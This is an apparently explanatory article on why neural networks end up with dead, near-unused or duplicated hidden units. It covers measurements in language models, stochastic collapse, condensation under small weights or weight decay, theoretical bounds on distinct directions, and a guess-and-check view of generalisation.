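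Each clone could reproduce the full layer's activity with only small errors, which were almost uncorrelated between clones. Using more units averages out these errors, much as averaging repeated measurements does. As the number of units grew, test error approached that of a large ensemble, and the remaining difference shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of units. The same relationship held for subsets of units and for whole networks of different widths. Beyond the critical size, extra units in this layer improved accuracy without learning new features.

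Clones appeared only when the networks were trained with weight decay and reached zero training error. Doimo (2025) calls both conditions necessary in a later thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*. Casper and colleagues found that redundancy grew faster than width even without weight decay. The results are compatible because the test for a clone is stricter. A clone must be able to replace the entire layer, whereas Casper and colleagues counted any unit as redundant if it added little to the variation in the layer's activity.

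### Dead units in language models

Each transformer layer includes a feed-forward block, which is a small network with one hidden layer. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for dead units in these hidden layers, using OPT language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive unit outputs exactly zero.

Voita and colleagues ran the models on more than 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) from sources that included Wikipedia, computer code, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the units were dead, meaning they never became active. Dead units were common only in the first half of the network. Larger models had more of them, and their remaining units were active less often.

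Many of the live units in the early layers responded to particular words. The largest model had 5,351 units that were each active for only a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "title" and "titles". Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited number of simple patterns, so a very wide layer can have more units than it needs. Later layers have to represent a much larger range of meanings. This explanation fits the location of the dead units, but the counts alone don't establish it.

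A unit that looks dead may also respond to something very rare. If it becomes active once in 100 million tokens on average, it has roughly an 80% chance of staying at zero throughout a sample of 20 million tokens.

Most later language models use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, which rarely output exactly zero. For example, SiLU turns an input of −5 into about −0.03. Researchers therefore have to decide how close to zero a unit's output must stay for the unit to count as dead. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) counted a unit as dead if its output stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. They checked the first, middle and last layers of several models on five datasets.

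Judging a unit's effect by whether its activity falls in a fixed range can be misleading. An activity of 0.05 can matter if the unit's outgoing weights are large. A unit that always outputs 0.5 carries no information about the input. Many recent models also use gated units, which multiply the activation function's output by a second weighted sum, so that output only partly determines the unit's effect.

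In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) used a relative test for dead units in models trained with the optimiser Muon. They kept each model's weights fixed and computed the updates that Muon would have made. A unit counted as dead if its share of the update was below 1% of the average and its typical activity was below 5% of the layer's median. They applied the test to Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, and to Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its units for each token.

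| Model | Layers | Dead units | Test used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | Some early layers | Over 70% | Always exactly zero |
| OPT-6.7B | First layer | 23.4% | Always exactly zero |
| Phi-2 | First layer | 21.5% | Always between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | First layer | 0.05% | Always between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | First layer | 0.02% | Always between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) | First layer | 0.00% | Always between −0.1 and 0.1 |
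| Rnj-1 | All layers | 1.1% | Small share of update and low activity |
| Laguna-XS.2 | First layer | 28.6% | Small share of update and low activity |

Dead units were still common in parts of some models in 2026, though other models had almost none. A smooth activation function does not by itself prevent them, since Phi-2 uses GELU and still has them. Models with many dead units had them mostly in early layers. Singh and Sajjad found that no more than 0.24% of units were dead in the middle and last layers of any full-precision model, and in Rnj-1 the share stayed below 0.1% after the tenth layer.

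Dewulf and colleagues also found that nearly the same units were dead on web text, code and mathematics. In Rnj-1, more than 99% of the dead units on each dataset were dead on all four, so these units probably don't specialise in one of those subjects. Dewulf and colleagues call the counts preliminary because a test on a finished model can't easily distinguish a dead unit from one that has learned a stable feature and no longer needs updating.

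### How many units take part?

Counts of dead units miss units that are active but have little effect. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the weights leading out of each unit. Its main task is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers from 0 to 30 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 31. The researchers kept 40% of the 961 possible pairs for testing. Networks trained on this task can show grokking, where they start to do well on new examples long after fitting the training set.

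For each of the n units in a layer, let aⱼ be the overall size of unit j's outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The share of units taking part is then:

participation = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)² / [n × (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)]

This equals 1 if all units have outgoing weights of the same size and 1/n if only one unit has any. If half the units have equal outgoing weights and the other half have none, it equals one half. Multiplying it by n gives an effective number of units. For the first of the network's two hidden layers, they found:

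| Width | Participation | Effective number of units |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.94 | 30 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 59 |
| 128 | 0.79 | 101 |
| 512 | 0.40 | 205 |
| 1,024 | 0.26 | 268 |
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 332 |

Width grew 64-fold, but the effective number of units grew only 11-fold. Test accuracy was at least 96% at every width.

Sager and colleagues also estimated how few units a trained network needs, which is different from its effective number of units. They repeatedly removed the unit whose removal least harmed the fit on the training data, and stopped just before test accuracy fell below 95%. On average, a layer of 256 units needed 70 of them and a layer of 2,048 needed 73, even though the wider layer spread its outgoing weights over more units. Individual runs at the larger width ranged from 33 to 98.

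The measure also doesn't account for how active each unit is. At width 256, participation was about 0.60 based on outgoing weights alone, but fell to 0.34 when each unit's outgoing weights were multiplied by its average activity.

The falling share depends on the learning rule as well as the task. When Sager and colleagues changed the rule so that every unit received an equally strong training signal, the effective number of units at width 2,048 rose from 332 to 2,046. In the pruning experiments at this width, networks trained with either rule began with a test accuracy of 99.8%. Pruning could still reduce the layer trained with the changed rule to 171 units on average, so a network may not need every unit even when their outgoing weights are nearly equal.

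Results on other tasks were mixed. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 units trained on 1,000 MNIST images, participation was already 0.99 under ordinary training. In a language model with 30 million parameters, the share of units with very small outgoing weights was either 24% or 0.9%, depending on how the training rule applied weight decay. The modular-addition figures show that a network can leave most of a wide layer nearly unused, but not how much of a layer other networks typically leave unused.

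### Redundancy spread across many units

Sometimes the redundancy is in a combination of weights rather than in particular units. In the two-copy network above, the function depends only on the sum of the two output weights, so weights of 1 and 2 give the same function as 103 and −100. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on the function.

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, extended this idea to all the parameters of a network. Their measure, the behavioural recovery rank, works as follows:

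1. Take a trained network and find the directions in which a small change to its parameters would alter its outputs most. A direction is a combination of changes that can involve every parameter.
2. Rank the directions by the size of that effect.
3. Start from a reference network, with all parameters at zero or at their random starting values. Restore only the part of the trained solution that lies along the top k directions.
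4. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k that brings performance back to a chosen level.

The first experiment used a task of known complexity. A "teacher" network with random weights and 10 hidden units produced the correct answers, and "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden units learned from 2,048 examples. Each extra student unit added 21 parameters. It raised the rank by an average of 10.8 directions while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 once the student was as wide.

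Matveev and colleagues call these regimes capacity-limited and task-saturated. Added units improve the result in the capacity-limited regime but hardly help in the task-saturated regime, where the network has already learned the task. The boundary depends on how closely the restored network must match the original performance, and the slowdown did not appear with very strict targets.

One-shot pruning, which removes weights or units without retraining, left much of this redundancy in place. Matveev and colleagues tried removing the smallest weights, those with the least estimated effect, and whole units. With all three methods, the number of parameters they had to keep continued to rise after the student matched the teacher. Pruning removes individual weights or units, whereas the redundant directions combine many of them. Recalculating the output weights after pruning recovered much of the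 difference, just as we can delete one of the two copies of ReLU(x − 1) if we adjust the other's weight.

However, a low rank does not immediately give a smaller network. Each direction contains as many numbers as the network has parameters, so storing the directions would take more space than storing the network.

On MNIST, by contrast, Matveev and colleagues found that the rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 units each. They read this as consistent with the capacity-limited regime. But test accuracy rose only from 96.7% with 64 units per layer to 96.9% with 160, which suggests that capacity was not limiting networks of those sizes.

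The MNIST evidence is also limited because the experiment used only one training run per width and its highest accuracy target was 92%, close to what a linear classifier achieves. Wider networks might simply spread similar learning over more directions. The teacher-student experiment is clearer because the number of units needed was known in advance.

### Small sets that a network cannot lose

Removing a few components can severely damage a very large network's performance, even if many of its units are idle. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such components in 21 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to the input and ranked components by how much their activity changed. They then switched the components off in that order until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold.

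Switching off between 3 and 45 components was enough to severely impair every model tested. In Qwen2.5-72B, switching off three of its more than 1.1 billion components raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400, and the model scored zero on all seven benchmarks. In models of about this size, switching off up to 1,000 randomly chosen components raised perplexity only gradually.

Most of these critical components are outputs of the feed-forward block, not hidden units in the sense used so far. The model adds these outputs to the list of numbers representing each token, which all later layers take as input. Hidden units inside the block mattered much less. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, switching off the ten highest-ranked hidden units raised perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5. Switching off 1,000 of them raised it to about 498, while switching off the model's four critical components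 raised it to 387,000.

Removing any one of the critical components also did little harm. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had four of them, and its normal perplexity was 17.9. Removing any one of the four left perplexity at 18.5 or lower, and removing any three left it at 24.9 or lower. Removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Testing each component separately would have suggested that all four were prunable. Whether a unit is prunable therefore depends on which others remain, and researchers can't predict the effect of removing several units by adding up the effects of removing each one.

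### Spare units and new tasks

Units that do little for one task can help a network learn another. Sager and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition and trained them further on subtraction, which uses similar features in new combinations. Ordinary networks, with about a third of their units nearly unused, took an average of 640 epochs to reach 90% test accuracy on subtraction. Networks starting from scratch needed 1,410 epochs, and those trained on addition with the modified learning rule, which left no units nearly unused, needed 1,540.

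To check whether the nearly unused units were responsible, Sager and colleagues removed them from ordinary networks before training on subtraction. Accuracy on addition did not change, but learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. These units accounted for about two thirds of the ordinary networks' advantage over the evenly spread ones.

The spare units did not help with every new task. All the networks that had learned addition were slower to learn multiplication, which needs different features, than networks starting from scratch. Relying on fewer units also made the ordinary networks more fragile. When Sager and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss did the most damage, test accuracy on addition fell below 50% after about 23 of the 256 units were gone, compared with 61 in the networks that relied on their units more evenly.

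## Why does training leave units inactive or duplicated?

Units often end up inactive or duplicated because those states are hard to leave. A unit whose weights are all zero gets no updates, and two identical units get the same updates, so they stay identical. Noisy updates, weight decay and small starting weights can each push units towards these states. The theory is most complete for networks with one hidden layer, but units also become inactive or duplicated in deep networks.

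### Why zero units and exact copies persist

Consider one training example in a network with one hidden layer. Let e be the error at the output, h a hidden unit's activity, a its outgoing weight and x the input. SGD changes the unit's weights in proportion to these quantities:

- **Outgoing weight:** e × h
- **Incoming weights:** e × a × (slope of the activation function) × x

Suppose a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight a are all zero. Its activity h is then zero for any activation function that outputs zero when its input is zero, such as ReLU, GELU or tanh. The outgoing weight gets no update because h is zero, and the incoming weights and bias get none because a is zero, so the unit stays at zero whatever the next batch contains.

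Two units with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights produce the same output and get the same updates, so they stay identical. The copies in the earlier example, 1·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), would separate because their outgoing weights differ, which makes the second unit's incoming weight change twice as fast as the first's.

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls these states invariant sets, which are sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 invariant sets in which a particular unit is zero and 499,500 in which a particular pair of units is identical. Weight decay preserves both kinds because it shrinks matching weights by the same factor. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) shows that exact copies also persist under Adam and under SGD with momentum (which carries over part of the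 previous updates), provided the optimiser starts afresh when the copies form. Dropout separates the copies because it can switch off one and leave the other on.

Nearly identical units can also stay that way for a long time. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) studies pairs of ReLU units that are almost identical after training. The updates that push them apart come from inputs that activate one unit but not the other. If 1 in 60,000 examples does this and SGD uses batches of 100, such an example appears only about once every 600 steps.

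Random starting weights almost never make a unit exactly zero or an exact copy of another, so something in training must bring units close to these states.

### How noise can pull a unit to zero

Each SGD batch gives a slightly different estimate of the best update, and these differences act as noise. Chen and colleagues showed that this noise can draw a unit towards zero even when the average update would make it grow. They call the effect stochastic collapse. It works as follows, with θ standing for the size of the unit's weights:

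1. At θ = 0, every batch gives an update of zero, so there is neither an average push nor any noise.
2. Close to zero, both grow in proportion to θ. The unit then follows dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB, where μ is the growth rate due to the average update, ζ is the strength of the noise and dB is a random fluctuation that averages zero.
3. Rises and falls of equal percentage do not cancel. A rise of 30% followed by a fall of 30% leaves 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 of the original size.
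4. This loss shows up in the logarithm of θ, which drifts at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2. If that rate is negative, the unit shrinks towards zero.

The table shows what happens to a unit that starts near zero with μ = 0.02:

| Noise ζ | Drift of log θ | Typical size after 200 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015 | 20 times the starting size |
| 0.2 | 0.02 − 0.02 = 0 | About the starting size |
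| 0.3 | 0.02 − 0.045 = −0.025 | 0.7% of the starting size |

With ζ = 0.1 the unit escapes, and with ζ = 0.3 it collapses. A positive μ means the training loss would fall if the unit grew, so the collapsed unit is not at a local minimum of the loss. Noise can therefore make SGD settle on a simpler network that fits the training data less well.

In this approximation, ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If ζ is 0.1, quadrupling the learning rate would double ζ to 0.2, the boundary between escape and collapse.

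Chen and colleagues also worked out when the unit in a network with a single hidden unit collapses if random noise is added to the labels. It collapses when the noise is strong compared with the relationship between inputs and labels that the unit could learn. By this rule, the units most likely to collapse are those that would contribute little.

The derivation treats SGD as a continuous process, so the threshold is an approximation for ordinary SGD, which moves in discrete steps. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026), which uses the same threshold, notes that both versions have the same invariant sets.

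It also relies on noise that fades as the unit approaches zero, because constant noise would push the unit away again. Constant noise can still leave ReLU units dead, since a ReLU unit is dead over a whole region of possible weights, not just at zero. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) examines this in tiny ReLU networks with 24 weights. In its theory, the long-run probability that the entire network outputs zero approaches 100% as weight decay becomes very weak. A likely reason is that the weights of dead units can then grow or drift without affecting the loss, so far more weight settings leave the network dead than fit the data.

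### Collapse in two deep networks

Chen and colleagues looked for stochastic collapse in two convolutional networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU's extra symmetries would have complicated the search.

The count of distinct units in a layer excluded units whose incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the layer's maximum. The remaining units were compared by the squared distance between their weight vectors, divided by the vectors' average squared length. This measure is 0 for identical units and about 2 for unrelated ones. Units less than 0.1 apart were grouped together.

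In some layers, nearly all pairs of units stayed close to 2 throughout training, while in others many pairs moved towards 0 and formed large groups of almost identical units. Units with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the theory of exact copies predicts. In VGG-16, the number of units doubles from 256 to 512 between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, but the share of distinct units fell sharply, so much of the added width went into copies or vanishing units.

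Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units. Adding fresh random errors to the labels in every batch, which increases the noise directly, also left fewer.

Chen and colleagues' theory predicts that smaller batches should have the same effect as a higher learning rate, but when they varied the batch size, the number of distinct units changed in a complicated way that differed between layers. They suspect that this is because SGD usually goes through the whole training set before reusing an image, and because they randomly altered the images during training, neither of which their theory includes.

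### When collapse improves test results

Collapse reduces overfitting if the units or connections that vanish were mainly fitting noise. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a linear network with two layers of weights. They used a teacher network with 64 inputs and 64 outputs to generate 1,024 training examples, then added noise to them. The teacher used only eight independent patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, while the student network could learn up to 64 patterns.

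Under the paper's assumptions, the student network learns each pattern separately. A pattern collapses if its strength s in the training data is below half the learning rate times the squared noise, ηζ²/2. Patterns that come only from noise in the data tend to be weak, so they fall below this threshold more often than the teacher network's patterns.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A pattern of strength 0.9 survives, while patterns of 0.4 and 0.2 shrink towards zero. If the learning rate then falls tenfold, the threshold drops to 0.05 and both weak patterns can grow again, but they start near zero. The weakest has shrunk the most and grows back the most slowly, so the student never learns it if training ends soon enough.

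In the simulation, Chen and colleagues trained student networks at a high learning rate for 50,000 steps, then at a tenth of that rate for another 10,000. Students with noisier updates had lower test error. Smaller batches also helped, whereas their effect on collapse in the deep networks was mixed.

The deep networks showed a similar benefit from a long period at a high learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had stopped improving by 10,000 steps, but Chen and colleagues continued some runs to 20,000 or 40,000 steps before lowering the rate to 0.01. The longer runs had fewer distinct units when the rate fell and ended with higher test accuracy. The theory predicts this result, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the benefit disappears when collapse is prevented.

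The threshold depends only on a pattern's strength, so collapse would also remove a real pattern that was weak. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) treats collapse as an obstacle to training because it can trap a network in a state with too little capacity. Their method removes almost all such states, and they found that it was associated with better training or performance in cases where trapping was a particular concern. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) calls the effect of collapse on generalisation unclear in broad settings.

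### Small starting weights and condensation

Training can also align units without any noise. In a process called condensation, the incoming weights of many units in a layer come to point in the same few directions. ReLU units that share a direction are redundant even if their weights differ in size, because their outputs are proportional.

Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, review the evidence that small starting weights favour this. In a network with one hidden layer, the process runs roughly as follows:

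1. With tiny weights, the network's output is close to zero. The error on each example is then almost equal to its target value and hardly changes at first.
2. Each unit's updates depend on its own weights and on this nearly fixed pattern of errors. They turn the unit towards a direction in which its activity matches the errors well.
3. Only a few directions are stable in this way, so many units have to share them.
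4. The weights take a long time to grow from their tiny starting size, which lets the units finish turning before they affect the output much.
5. As the first groups fit part of the target, the remaining errors change. Units then turn towards other directions, and the number of groups typically rises.

In one experiment, a ReLU network with 100 hidden units learned a curve made of four ReLU pieces. The weight vectors of its active units clustered around a few directions, and the number of these directions grew during training. Units that output zero on every training input never changed direction because they received no gradient.

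The activation function also affects how many directions the units align in at the start of training. With tanh, units aligned along one line, pointing either way, while with x·tanh(x) they aligned along two lines.

The starting weights in these experiments were often far smaller than usual. For the network with 100 hidden units, they had a standard deviation of 0.0001, while a common default rule would give about 0.1 for a layer with 100 inputs. Such small weights make training slow, because they stay near zero for a long time before the network begins to fit the data.

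### Why lazy training does not align units

In a wide layer, the size of the starting weights can determine whether training changes what the units respond to (feature learning) or leaves it almost unchanged (lazy training).

Suppose N units must produce a combined output of about 1. Each unit contributes its activity times its outgoing weight, and its activity is about the same size as its incoming weights. If the contributions all have the same sign, each must be about 1/N, so each weight must be about 1/√N. For 10,000 units, each weight is about 0.01.

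- **Starting weights of about 0.1:** These are ten times larger than necessary. The random contributions partly cancel at first, and changing each weight by about 1% in a helpful direction is enough to produce the output. The units keep their random directions.
- **Starting weights of about 0.001:** These have to grow about tenfold. The updates then outweigh the random starting values, so the units can end up pointing in the same few directions.

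Xu, Zhang and Zhou review a theorem that makes this precise for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the layer's width N grows, the relative change in the incoming weights approaches zero if the starting weights shrink more slowly than 1/√N, and grows without limit if they shrink faster. The mean-field scaling described earlier lies on the boundary, where the changes are comparable to the starting weights.

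This result concerns infinitely wide layers, so real networks do not switch abruptly from one behaviour to the other. Xu, Zhang and Zhou describe condensation as a tendency that training settings can strengthen or weaken. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the last convolutional layer showed clear groups of similar units, but the first layer did not.

Dropout can produce condensation even with starting weights of normal size, because the network does better if the remaining units can compensate for those switched off. This is compatible with dropout's effect on exact copies, since units can have similar outputs without having identical weights.

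### How weight decay aligns units without noise

Weight decay can also move a network out of lazy training. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units on four points from a curve that two units could represent exactly. Starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.12, large enough for lazy training. Every update used all four points, so there was no noise from sampling batches. Training went through three stages:

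1. **Fitting:** The error on the four points fell to a low level within a few hundred updates. The units still pointed in many directions.
2. **Compression:** Until about update 16,000, weight decay shrank the units' contributions, and the directions began to narrow.
3. **Condensation:** The contributions were now nearly constant, but the units kept turning until, by update 80,000, they formed tight groups around a few directions. Two of the groups made most of the contribution.

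Test error fell long after the network had fitted the training points, as in grokking. The learned curve gradually moved closer to the target as the units aligned.

Weight decay keeps units turning indirectly, by preventing the error from reaching zero. Fitting the data competes with keeping the weights small, so a little error always remains. Without weight decay, the network would fit the points exactly and the units would stop turning. The decay itself doesn't turn a unit, because it shrinks all of the unit's incoming weights by the same percentage, which leaves their direction unchanged.

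That error grows during compression. In a simplified version with one training example, the remaining error is λ/(K + λ) of the target, where λ is the strength of weight decay and K measures how strongly the network's output responds to weight updates. If shrinking weights reduce K from 99λ to 9λ, the error rises from 1% to 10% of the target. A larger error turns the units more strongly towards the few stable directions.

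A unit that is off for all the training points gets no updates from the data, so it keeps its direction. Weight decay still shrinks its weights, which ended this run at about 0.03% of their starting size.

Xu, Lin and colleagues also compared three runs on the same four points:

| Starting weights | Weight decay | Speed of fitting | Final directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | None | Fast | Scattered |
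| Large | 0.001 | Fast | Two dominant groups and one that contributes little |
| Small | None | Slow | Two dominant groups, with some small units scattered |

Either weight decay or small starting weights was therefore enough to produce condensation here, without noise. The proofs cover networks with a single input and make additional assumptions about the later stages, for example that stable directions move slowly. They do not show that the final directions match the target's, and on other targets the network ended with more directions than it needed.

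### A theoretical limit on the number of directions

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves that even an infinitely wide network can end up with a limited number of distinct units. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, mean-field scaling, weight decay of any positive strength and SGD with added random noise. It describes what such a network has learned after unlimited training, in the limit as the added noise shrinks towards zero.

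In that limit, the units' incoming weights and biases point in at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane (a straight line, in two dimensions) can divide the training inputs in two. Units that share a direction can be merged, so the network's effective width is at most 2P − 1.

Two details matter for counting P. Swapping the two sides of a line does not give a new split, and having all the points on one side counts as a split. Take five points at the corners of a pentagon:

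- One split puts all five points on the same side.
- Five splits separate one corner from the other four.
- Five splits separate two neighbouring corners from the other three.

This makes P = 11, so the bound is 2 × 11 − 1 = 21 directions. The bound is the same for any five points in the plane with no three on a line.

The factor of two appears because a ReLU unit can be active on either side of its line. That gives 22 patterns of activity on the five points. In one of them the unit is off for every point, so it cannot help fit the data, which leaves 21. Liang and colleagues also proved that no two of the final directions produce the same pattern, if a unit counts as neither on nor off for a point exactly on its line.

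For M points in general position (with no special alignments) and d inputs, the number of splits is:

P = C(M − 1, 0) + C(M − 1, 1) + … + C(M − 1, d)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five points and two inputs, this gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, as before.

When M is no larger than d + 1, a hyperplane can produce every possible split. P is then 2^(M − 1), and the bound becomes 2^M − 1. MNIST images have 784 inputs, so the bound doubles with each extra image up to 785:

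| Training images | Bound on directions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Ten images are enough for the bound to exceed the 1,000 units of the example network in the first section. The bound does restrict an infinitely wide network, but it is too large to be useful for a practical one with high-dimensional data. Even with two inputs, 1,000 points give a bound of 999,001.

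Real networks may use far fewer directions than the bound allows. Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 units on nine points in the plane, for which the bound is 73 directions. The units that had not shrunk almost to zero gathered into a small number of groups, each less than 0.05 degrees across. The small starting weights, with a standard deviation of only 0.001, could have contributed to this grouping, although the theorem does not require them.

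A limited effective width doesn't guarantee good results on new data either. The bound on width grows with the size of the training set, and functions with a limited number of pieces can still be very irregular. Liang and colleagues suggest deriving a guarantee from a separate limit on how steep the learned function can be. Stronger weight decay tightens this limit.

### Which explanation fits deep networks?

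The explanations differ in what they require and in how far experiments support them:

| Explanation | Noise | Weight decay | Small starting weights | Theory | Evidence in deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic collapse | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Behaviour near invariant sets in many kinds of network | VGG-16 and ResNet-18 |
| Condensation from small weights | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Mostly one hidden layer | Small transformers |
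| Condensation from weight decay | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | One hidden layer, one input | One small transformer |
| Limit of 2P − 1 directions | Needed for the proof | Needed | Not needed | One infinitely wide hidden layer | None |

Stochastic collapse has the best evidence in deep networks, but the experiments do not separate it from the effect of weight decay, which Chen and colleagues used in all their deep networks. Under SGD, weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength, so a higher learning rate also means more shrinkage over the same number of steps. Either stochastic collapse or weight decay could therefore explain why there were fewer distinct units at high learning rates.

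The experiment with label errors is better evidence that noise is the cause, because it kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed. But wrong labels also weaken the patterns in the data, which could itself leave fewer units with something to learn.

In practice the causes probably act together. Weight decay of strength λ pulls units towards zero, so the drift near a zero unit becomes μ − λ − ζ²/2. With μ = 0.02 and ζ = 0.1, noise alone is too weak to make the unit collapse, but adding weight decay of more than 0.015 would do it. Doimo and colleagues found groups of interchangeable units only in networks trained with weight decay, which is also consistent with it playing a role.

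*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) gives further evidence from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam. The number of dead units, out of 3,904, rose suddenly early in training, and few recovered later. More units died with higher learning rates and stronger regularisation, and units also died with activation functions other than ReLU. The paper attributes the deaths to noise that is weaker where a unit is inactive, so units drift into the inactive region more easily than they leave it.

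The evidence from transformers is more limited. Xu, Lin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a task that combined simple additions and subtractions. With unusually strong weight decay of 0.8, the weights in its attention layers aligned into groups, and the network did much better on combinations left out of training than it did without weight decay. The weights did not align without weight decay. However, they ran each setting only once, and the alignment was in attention weights, whereas researchers have counted dead units in the feed-forward blocks of language models. These experiments therefore do not establish why those units died.

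### Units that die by accident

ReLU units can also die from a single update that is too large. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(0.5x + 0.1) for inputs between 0 and 1. For a training example with x = 1, the unit's output is too high, and the loss gradient is 0.5 for both the weight and the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, the unit becomes ReLU(0.45x + 0.05) and remains active. With a learning rate of 1, it becomes ReLU(0x − 0.4), which is zero for every input, so the unit no longer receives a gradient from any example.

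The 2024 survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* lists high learning rates and large negative biases as common causes of inactive units. It recommends lower learning rates, suitable starting weights and batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to units. An inactive unit in a deeper layer can sometimes recover if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs, but its weights get no useful updates until then.

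A large training step can inactivate a useful unit as easily as a spare one, so losing units this way does not necessarily simplify the network in a helpful way. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) analyses how training can fail to reach the lowest possible error, using the fact that inactive ReLU units receive no gradient.

Dead units are a particular problem when a network must keep learning new tasks. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) compared networks with different activation functions and settings on a series of tasks. Networks with fewer than about 8% dead units consistently averaged 27–33% accuracy, while those with more than 25% dead units averaged 20% or lower. The correlation between dead units and accuracy was moderate (−0.51), and some networks did badly for other reasons.

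The nearly unused units in the previous section, which helped networks learn subtraction after addition, had small outgoing weights but could still learn. A dead ReLU unit takes up the same space in the network but cannot learn a new task unless something reactivates it.

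## Is the training method responsible, or would most networks that fit the data do as well?

Both the network and the training method matter. In small experiments, networks with random weights that happen to fit the training data do far better than chance on new data, and making them wider does little harm. SGD usually finds better solutions than random sampling, though the gap may shrink as the training set grows.

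Noise, weight decay and small starting weights all act through training. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) sets out the usual view that gradient-based training has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends to find solutions that generalise well without being explicitly set up to do so. Another explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data may take up far more room than those that don't. If so, almost any way of finding a fit would probably find one that generalises well.

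We can separate the effect of the training method from what most networks that fit the data would do anyway by using a procedure called guess and check. It draws every weight at random, keeps the network if it gets all the training examples right, and otherwise starts again. This procedure doesn't favour any of the weight settings that fit, so its results show what a typical fitting network does.

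### Counting the copies of a small network

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and no biases. Its output is a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x), and each of the four weights can be −1, 0 or 1. That allows 3⁴ = 81 settings, but they produce only 13 different functions:

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Zero for every input | 29 |
| ReLU(x), −ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) or −ReLU(−x) | 10 each |
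| x, −x, the absolute value of x, or minus the absolute value | 2 each |
| Twice any of the four functions in the second row | 1 each |

ReLU(x) needs only one unit, which can be either of the two, and the other must contribute nothing. The spare unit contributes nothing if its output weight is zero, whatever its input weight (three settings), or if its input weight is zero and its output weight is 1 or −1 (two settings). So 2 × 5 = 10 settings of the weights compute ReLU(x). Only two settings compute the absolute value of x, because it needs one unit for positive x and the other for negative x, and the only choice is which unit handles which.

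Suppose the correct function is ReLU(x) and the only training example has input 1 and target 1. Fourteen parameter settings fit this example. Ten of them compute ReLU(x), two compute x and two compute the absolute value of x. Guess and check therefore finds the correct function 71% of the time, even though the network can express three functions that fit.

A third hidden unit raises the number of copies from 10 to 84, but 150 settings now fit the example, so the chance of finding the right function falls to 56%. More data can offset this drop. A second example, with input −1 and target 0, would rule out every wrong function at either width.

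### How many examples are enough?

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turned this counting into a theorem for yes-or-no tasks. They assume that a small "teacher" network gives the correct label for every input. Let p be the probability that a larger "student" network with random weights computes the same function as the teacher. The argument then runs as follows:

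1. Guess and check needs about 1/p guesses to hit a copy of the teacher. A copy fits all the training examples, so the procedure stops there if it has not stopped already.
2. In effect, it chooses from about 1/p functions that it drew without looking at the data.
3. A function that is wrong on a share ε of new examples fits N training examples with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN).
4. Once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε, it is unlikely that any of the bad functions in the list fits the data.

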